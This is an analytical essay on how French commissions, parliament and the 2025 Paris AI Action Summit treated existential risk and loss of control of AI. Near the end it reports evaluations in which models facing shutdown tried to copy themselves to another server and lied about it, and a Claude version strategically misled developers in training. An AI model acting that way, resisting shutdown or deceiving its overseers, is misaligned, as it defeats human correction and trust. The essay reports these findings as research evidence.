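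- Risks of imperfection arise because AI systems work with probabilities and make mistakes. A chatbot invented court cases for an American lawyer, who did not notice.
- Risks of malicious use include forgeries, cyberattacks and weapons. The Commission expects defenders to keep up with criminals if they adopt AI as well. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for its view that generative AI makes biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search does. That was a finding about the models of the time, so it needs repeating for each new generation.
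- Systemic risks affect society as a whole "and even" humanity as a whole. The Commission mentions changes to jobs and the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries and companies, and comes to existential risk last.

The Commission's report says that no AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" pose an existential threat. It argues that such prospects call for vigilance but cannot be "the alpha and omega of our approach", because they are hypothetical and may never materialise. It therefore says that France needs the ability to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it can spot new risks early, as well as national and international governance to respond to them.

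The Commission's conclusion is better than its argument. Unlike de Ganay and Gillot in 2017, the Commission accepts that an uncertain danger is a reason to develop ways to detect it. It also proposes a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for how to audit them. Apart from the pause itself, this is close to what the signatories of the Pause letter wanted. But the Commission assumes without argument that a machine must outdo people at everything before it can threaten them. A system that was far better than any human at programming and persuasion might be dangerous enough, even if it was very bad at physical tasks such as plumbing. The diagram of risks in this section even includes "critical emergent behavior", which the Commission never explains but which roughly means that a system develops dangerous abilities or habits nobody planned.

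The Commission returns to the subject at the end of the chapter, under the question "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" It expects machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, but "in all likelihood" gradually, as assistants become steadily more competent. It gives no reason for ruling out a sudden jump, which is what Bengio most fears. It also describes a possible dystopia, in which manipulation weakens democracy, workers no longer find a place, and a few companies own the technology. In this future, people lose a good deal to other people rather than to machines. Similarly, when the Commission warns elsewhere that France risks "losing control of our future", it means losing control to the United States and China.

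### The co-chairs before parliament

Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions to OPECST and the Senate's foresight delegation on 26 March 2024. In OPECST's record of the session, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), neither mentions extinction or loss of control in just over an hour and a half. Aghion described the fear of AI as a fear of mass unemployment and of power and wealth concentrated in a few hands. He said he and his colleagues had wanted to avoid excessive pessimism or optimism. Bouverot spoke of social and environmental risks, and said France had noticed the harm from social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake.

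No member of parliament asked about extinction either. They asked about budgets, data, the French language, deepfakes and fraud. Sylvie Vermeillet, a senator, came closest when she asked whether AI would develop at the expense of human intelligence. Stéphane Piednoir, the president of OPECST, hoped better knowledge of AI would mean "less science fiction and more action" (moins dans la science-fiction et davantage dans l'action), though the fantasies he had in mind were mostly economic. The Commission had called for vigilance in its report two weeks earlier, but the subject did not come up in the discussion.

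### The counter-report

Pause IA, a campaign group led by Maxime Fournes that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, then wrote a critique of the whole report. The group calls the critique a "counter-expertise" and planned to publish it with the backing of outside experts and organisations.

The hearing of March 2024 can look like a reply to the counter-expertise, but the finished version probably appeared at least half a year later, in the autumn of 2024 or after. A draft English summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, still has blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations, and its file identifier points to September 2024 at the earliest. Neither co-chair of the Commission seems to have answered the counter-expertise in public.

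Pause IA calls the Commission's report a missed opportunity. It mainly objects that the Commission's approach is unscientific because it disregards the opinions of a significant portion of AI experts "without providing any justification". The group also alleges methodological bias and conflicts of interest.

The complaint about missing justification is correct as far as extinction is concerned. In the section on fear, the Commission answers none of the arguments of the scientists who signed the Statement. It names none of them either, not even Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, a member of the Commission. Nor does it give LeCun's reasons for thinking that safe design is feasible. A government would learn almost nothing from the section about why eminent researchers disagree on extinction.

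"Disregards" goes too far, though, since the Commission reports that a warning exists and recommends evaluating advanced systems partly because of it. "Unscientific" is also unfair to the report as a whole. For the chapter on employment, the Commission did an original study of French companies and found that those that adopted AI created more jobs than they destroyed. But it did not put the same effort into studying the gravest risk on its list as it put into jobs and growth.

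Members had conflicts of interest in that they stood to gain or lose from what they recommended. Mensch's company could profit from public investment in French AI and from subsidised computing power. The Commission supports open models, which Meta had made central to its strategy. The Commission says that its members sat in a personal capacity and that it worked independently of the executive and the legislature, but its statement on independence does not mention companies.

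It is much harder to show that these interests shaped the passage on extinction. LeCun had expressed the same opinion for years, and an economist or trade unionist who owned no shares could also have found the scenario far-fetched. The Commission also wants tougher competition policy, which Meta and Google would be unlikely to welcome. The government had asked it to put France at the forefront of AI, so it was always likely to recommend faster development. A better criticism is that the government could have given one of the fifteen seats to someone who took the risk seriously, whose arguments the other members would then have had to answer every week.

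Mistral was lobbying on European law in the same months. Three French members of parliament, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), recount in *ChatGPT, et après ?* that the EU's draft AI Act originally regulated AI according to its uses, and that legislators then added rules for foundation models, the large models on which many products run. Mistral objected that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models, and Cédric O also campaigned for lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding obligations for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They got part of what they wanted in the compromise of December 2023, under which all general-purpose models have to meet some transparency rules, with exemptions for open ones, and only the most powerful, those with "systemic risk", face heavier duties such as testing. The public debate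 was about whether Europe could still compete with American companies, and extinction played little part in it. Some supporters of strict rules did have extinction in mind, however, and in the law's preamble the legislators included models that escape human control or copy themselves among the systemic risks.

### OPECST returns to the subject

The deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin wrote their report for OPECST, which adopted it at the end of November 2024. It devotes about twelve pages to existential risk, under a heading that ends with "Terminator-style scenarios" (scénarios à la Terminator). They had heard from Bengio, Ganascia and Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. Campos told them that AI would probably cause his death. They had also met LeCun in New York.

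Their main argument is that AGI is possible but uncertain, that a singularity beyond it is less likely, and that an existential risk resulting from the singularity is less likely still. This ordering is sound, since each step requires the one before, but it doesn't show how large the final probability is. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has an 80 per cent chance, that superhuman AI follows in half of those cases, and that one in ten of these ends in catastrophe. The probability also declines at every step, but the result is 4 per cent, which is close to the figure that worried Bengio.

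The rapporteurs are also unsure about the first link. On page 172 they write that no rational analysis justifies predicting AGI in the short or medium term, but on the next page they call its arrival "fairly probable" (assez probable) if models keep improving as they grow. They also point to signs that progress was about to level off, including press reports that OpenAI's next model was disappointing. Sam Altman denied that there was a wall, and rapid progress since then has proved him right.

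Sabatou and colleagues divide the debate into techno-pessimists, moderate pessimists and techno-optimists. They believe that the techno-pessimists offer a false choice between stopping AI through a moratorium and upgrading humans to compete with it (transhumanism). Ganascia suggested to them that this choice suits people who sell the upgrade, such as Musk, who owns the brain-implant company Neuralink. The rapporteurs agree that the pessimism may sometimes be a front (faux nez) for transhumanism. They also report that Stuart Russell, a leading British AI researcher at Berkeley, had told their predecessors about the 2015 letter: "we made good use of Stephen Hawking" (nous avons bien utilisé Stephen Hawking).

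This describes Musk quite well and the others badly. The rapporteurs name Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, as someone who holds both positions, but Kurzweil publicly objected to the Pause letter. They list Bengio among the letter's signatories in their passage on techno-pessimists, then four pages later present him as the leading example of a moderate. If a moderate can sign the letter, wanting a pause does not make a person a transhumanist. They find Bengio's position better founded scientifically and note that he called himself "agnostic" about AGI, but object that he still relies on "the postulate of an existential risk" (le postulat d'un risque existentiel). Bengio claims only that the risk might exist, which is consistent with being agnostic and does not postulate the risk.

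The rapporteurs say very little about loss of control itself, whereas De Ganay and Gillot had at least discussed "red buttons" for switching AI systems off. They quote Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, who wrote that with superintelligence the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself, but they never explain why this is mistaken. They object that pessimists treat machines like people when they imagine them overtaking and threatening humanity. However, a badly specified goal could cause the same problem in a machine with no human traits.

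OPECST's view of AGI had therefore changed more than its view of the danger. In 2017 its rapporteurs placed strong AI beyond the medium term, while in 2024 their successors said it might arrive within that period. They took Bengio's proposals seriously and accepted that worried specialists deserved a hearing. But they still called the existential risk "very hypothetical" (très hypothétique) and repeated the 2017 recommendation to demystify AI. In its summary, OPECST again referred to "irrational anxieties" (angoisses irrationnelles), but added that expectations were also excessive. At the OPECST meeting on the report, its first vice-president, Pierre Henriet, said that a technological revolution had taken place in the six years since Villani's report and that another might follow within the next six.

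## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and what followed

About ten weeks after OPECST adopted its report, heads of state, ministers and company leaders met at the Grand Palais in Paris for the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which France co-chaired with India. It was the third in a series that began with the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Participants there discussed how advanced AI might help terrorists build weapons or might escape human control, and thirty countries agreed to support a scientific report on such dangers. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to assess and manage the severe risks of their models.

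### How France changed the summit

France replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title. Safety became part of trustworthy AI, one of five themes. The others were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The sessions ran in parallel. The programme did not mention the possibility that an AI system might escape human control.

Bouverot was still finishing the AI Commission's report when Macron asked her to prepare the summit. Shortly before it opened, an interviewer raised the absence of existential risk from the agenda, and she answered, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, during "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that public discussion had since moved on. She wanted to talk about jobs, the environment and access to AI outside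 the few countries that dominate it. She therefore planned a foundation to pay for public datasets and small models, and a coalition to measure and reduce AI's energy use. Companies had already made "quite a lot" of safety promises, she said, so she preferred to make those fit together rather than seek new ones.

Most of this is reasonable, and Bengio said that he fully supported spreading the benefits of AI more widely. But he complained that loss of control was no longer on the programme. The explanation for its absence depends on Bouverot's claim about evidence, not on the longer agenda, since the organisers could have given it one session among many.

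Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had warned seven months earlier that France would have to do more than reject the existing framing, because French public and expert opinion both favoured caution and the EU's AI Act already covers loss of control. They also warned that France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies.

Bouverot did little to dispel that suspicion before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she told deputies that the summit had "a clear economic objective" (un objectif économique clair), which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She repeated this aim when a deputy asked what concrete result she hoped for. She also said that training and experiment would "demystify"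 AI and reduce people's fears, much as OPECST had recommended in 2017.

Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, was the only speaker that morning to use the word "existential". He described two schools of thought, the techno-optimists and the "alarmists" (les alarmistes), who stress potentially existential risks, but did not say which was right. Deputies of all parties asked about electricity, jobs, racist and sexist bias, the new Chinese model DeepSeek, and the badly paid workers in Kenya, Madagascar and India who prepare training data. Jean-Paul Lecoq came closest to the subject of existential risk when he asked whether an ethics commission could restrain AI, particularly in weapons, as one had restrained cloning. In parliament, at least, people were now discussing other things, as Bouverot had said.

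### What was said in Paris

The scientists met first, on 6 and 7 February, at the Institut Polytechnique outside Paris. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, opened the conference. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* recounts that he called it "nonsense" to think companies could save humanity by turning all its knowledge into a "super AGI". LeCun repeated his view that training AI on text alone would never lead to human intelligence. He wanted researchers to give up generative models and reinforcement learning, and to build systems that were "safe by design".

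In the Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), the hosts reported a consensus that AGI did not exist and "may never come to fruition in its classical definition". This overstates the doubts of the two best-known sceptics. Jordan dismissed claims that AGI was close as "hype and hysteria", but also said that it "will happen someday, I don't say it won't", according to Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). LeCun has long accepted that machines will surpass people. Both men were arguing about when and how AGI would arrive. LeCun's advice on how to get there has held up poorly, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at reasoning.

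Bouverot opened the summit on 10 February. *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a Xinhua report in China Daily, quotes her as saying it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". She also warned that AI's current environmental course was unsustainable, according to Milmo's *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit* (2025).

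Several critics wrote that she had dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and they probably understood her correctly. She named no risk in the sentence that Xinhua quotes, and by itself it could be a request for practical examples. But she had recently used the same phrase about Bletchley, in an interview in which she said there was no evidence that AI might escape control. Banners in the main hall also carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Chloé Touzet for RUSI, a London defence institute.

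Macron closed the first day with a speech about investment and speed, which the French government published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres that would run on nuclear electricity. Donald Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill" for oil, and Macron answered that in France one need only "plug, baby, plug". He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, and told his audience, "Let's rush." He said that France would protect copyright, children and human creativity, but did not mention loss of control. He turned to regulation the next day, when he told the summit that he favoured less red tape but that trustworthy AI still needed rules, as DW reported.

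The company heads agreed with him. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Google's Sundar Pichai says the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Mistral's Mensch asks Europeans to adopt AI faster.

### The safety report and the declaration

The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out on 29 January, in time for the summit. Bengio led the work, with 96 experts nominated by thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The experts agreed that existing systems could not permanently escape human control, but they differed widely on how likely this was within the next several years.

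On its page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the British government states that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris". That is true only in a loose sense. Bengio presented it on the Thursday before the summit at the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chairs. He told journalists there that he was most scared by the possibility "that humanity could disappear within 10 years", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He presented it again on the second day of the summit, at a conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised with Microsoft and other partners. At the summit proper, discussion of the report took place in "a back room", writes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

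This is hard to reconcile with Bouverot's stated wish to work from the level of scientific consensus, whatever that was. The report was the closest thing to a consensus that anyone had produced, and although it supported her view of the AI systems of the time, it did not support leaving the subject out.

The French presidency published the final declaration as *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The fifth of its six numbered paragraphs is about safety. The signatories state that "trust and safety must progress" (la confiance et la sécurité doivent progresser) if people are to benefit from AI. They acknowledge the role of Bletchley and Seoul, "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promise to keep addressing the risks AI may pose to the integrity of information. They do not mention extinction, loss of control or Bengio's report. The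 more specific plans concern other subjects, including an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

Fifty-eight states, including China, Canada, Belgium and Switzerland, signed the summit's declaration, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused to sign.

A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason. Vice-President JD Vance made the American attitude fairly clear when he said in his speech that nobody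 would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

*The Paris Summit*, by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, repeats reports that the American delegation had objected to any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. American pressure can explain only part of this omission, because the French organisers had already left loss of control out of their own programme.

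### The objections

Four days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute sent Macron and Bouverot a letter in French, *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (2025). The institute organized its recommendations under Macron's three headings of science, solutions and standards. Under science, it asked for independent experts to discuss how likely loss of control was and what could reduce the risk, for a live demonstration of dangerous abilities, and for two national safety institutes to test the same model together. It also asked governments to set red lines for AI systems, covering autonomous replication or improvement, the pursuit of power, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

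The letter's French wording may not have helped. Where English-speaking researchers write "power-seeking", the letter uses "volonté de puissance", the usual French translation of Nietzsche's "will to power". The researchers mean the tendency Bengio had described, to gather resources because they help with almost any task. A French reader could easily take the phrase to mean the drive to dominate, which LeCun denies that machines have. The letter's term for "deception", "pratiques frauduleuses" (fraudulent practices), sounds like consumer fraud.

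In an AFP story carried by The News, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor outside Paris must first show government experts that it is safe, and that he wanted the same rule for AI. Stuart Russell suspected that France had downgraded safety to signal to companies that they could do business there without obligations. When the draft declaration leaked, he called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

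Russell's phrase is too strong for a non-binding text. One more sentence on loss of control would not have changed what any laboratory did. The summit's treatment of the Seoul commitments probably mattered more. The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris, and Campos and Touzet complain that the programme included no follow-up. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hurriedly found rooms in hotels around the city for presentations of the frameworks. This spared companies that had done nothing some embarrassment and gave those that had done careful work little recognition from governments.

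The critics disagreed on a remedy. The Future of Life Institute suggested that future summits have two tracks, one for the most advanced systems and another for wider opportunities, and Campos and Touzet favoured a similar arrangement. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought steering the next summit, in India, back towards safety would be a mistake, because a meeting that mixed extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would handle none of them well. He wanted a separate, narrower process that the Americans might accept. His argument partly vindicates Bouverot, since it implies that a large general summit was the wrong place to discuss extreme risks, although France had not offered another place to discuss them.

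### The defence, and the protests over present harms

Some commentators were delighted by the move away from the "AI safety" framing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* welcomed the chance to "marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI" for good, and traced what it considered excessive attention to those risks to the Pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Three Oxford scholars, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, were more measured. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, they welcomed the move but were disappointed with what governments did with it.

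Their defence is a form of the diversion argument, which the Bletchley summit had given some support. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended, found its focus on existential risk "really problematic". But if attention to extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have taken its place on the Paris agenda, and they did so only partly. Energy and work got their observatories, and Bouverot made the environment a real subject of the summit. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too, and investment took up much of the remaining agenda. Paris is only one case, but it suggests that attention to extinction was not the main thing keeping discrimination and surveillance off the agenda.

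Like Russell, French campaigners against AI's present harms were unhappy with the summit. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, joined other groups in a coalition called Hiatus, which opposes the mass deployment of AI and objects to its effects on public services, working conditions and the environment. The philosopher Éric Sadin held a counter-summit in a Paris theatre on the opening day, where people from several professions described how AI was affecting their work. These critics and the Future of Life Institute both thought that the state was promoting an industry it ought to restrain, but they disagreed about why it needed restraining and did not campaign together.

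Bouverot defended the summit in the article *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (14 February 2025). She wrote that people must master AI and direct it towards shared progress, reconciling innovation with sovereignty and social and environmental responsibility.

### The rest of 2025, and the question of evidence

The French government was doing more about safety than its speeches suggested. On 31 January, ten days before the summit, it announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle). INESIA brings together existing public bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and Inria. Its tasks include evaluating AI models and studying systemic risks to national security. Both the AI Commission and its critics had wanted France to be able to test advanced models. A government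 can reasonably test them even if it doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, but an institute like INESIA has little reason to look for a risk when officials say there is no evidence of it.

In September the French Center for AI Safety (Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, CeSIA) helped take the argument to the United Nations by organising the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and Hinton. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. They warned that meaningful human control would become harder to maintain, and also listed mass unemployment, disinformation and human rights violations, concerns that a campaigner from Hiatus could have shared. The Future of Life Institute had already asked Macron for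 red lines in February, but this time a French organisation was among those leading the campaign.

French sceptics also held their position. In a talk in December 2024, Daniel Andler, a philosopher of cognitive science, had sorted AI systems by whether they would be beneficial or dangerous and whether "present achievements and available ideas" supported them. Andler (2024) put AGI among the unsupported promises, and said that some dangerous systems were "mercifully" unsupported too. His realistic dangers included near-perfect companion chatbots. The scheme is useful because it makes people specify which danger they mean, but a system's place in it depends on the state of research and can change within a year. In October 2025 Andler spoke at a symposium at the Collège de France on whether AGI was a "mirage". Aghion gave a talk there the same afternoon called *Should we fear AI?* (2025). The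 AI Commission had answered "No" to almost exactly the same question.

Bouverot's claim of "no evidence" was defensible in February 2025 if she meant that no existing system could permanently escape human control, but wrong if she meant that nothing observed so far had any bearing on the risk. In December 2024, testers at Apollo Research had told leading models in a fictional scenario that they faced shutdown, and some of the models had tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. That month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research also found that a version of Anthropic's model Claude strategically misled its developers during training. Bengio said before the summit that many recent papers showed AI systems developing self-preservation goals. The evidence has grown since. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* included new findings on how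 hard it is to monitor and control AI, according to an encyclopedia entry on the report. None of this amounts to a permanent loss of control or shows that one is likely, but the models in these experiments did misbehave in the ways Bengio had warned about.

Bengio and more than 100 experts published a second edition of the safety report on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They intended it to inform the next summit, which India was to host later that month.
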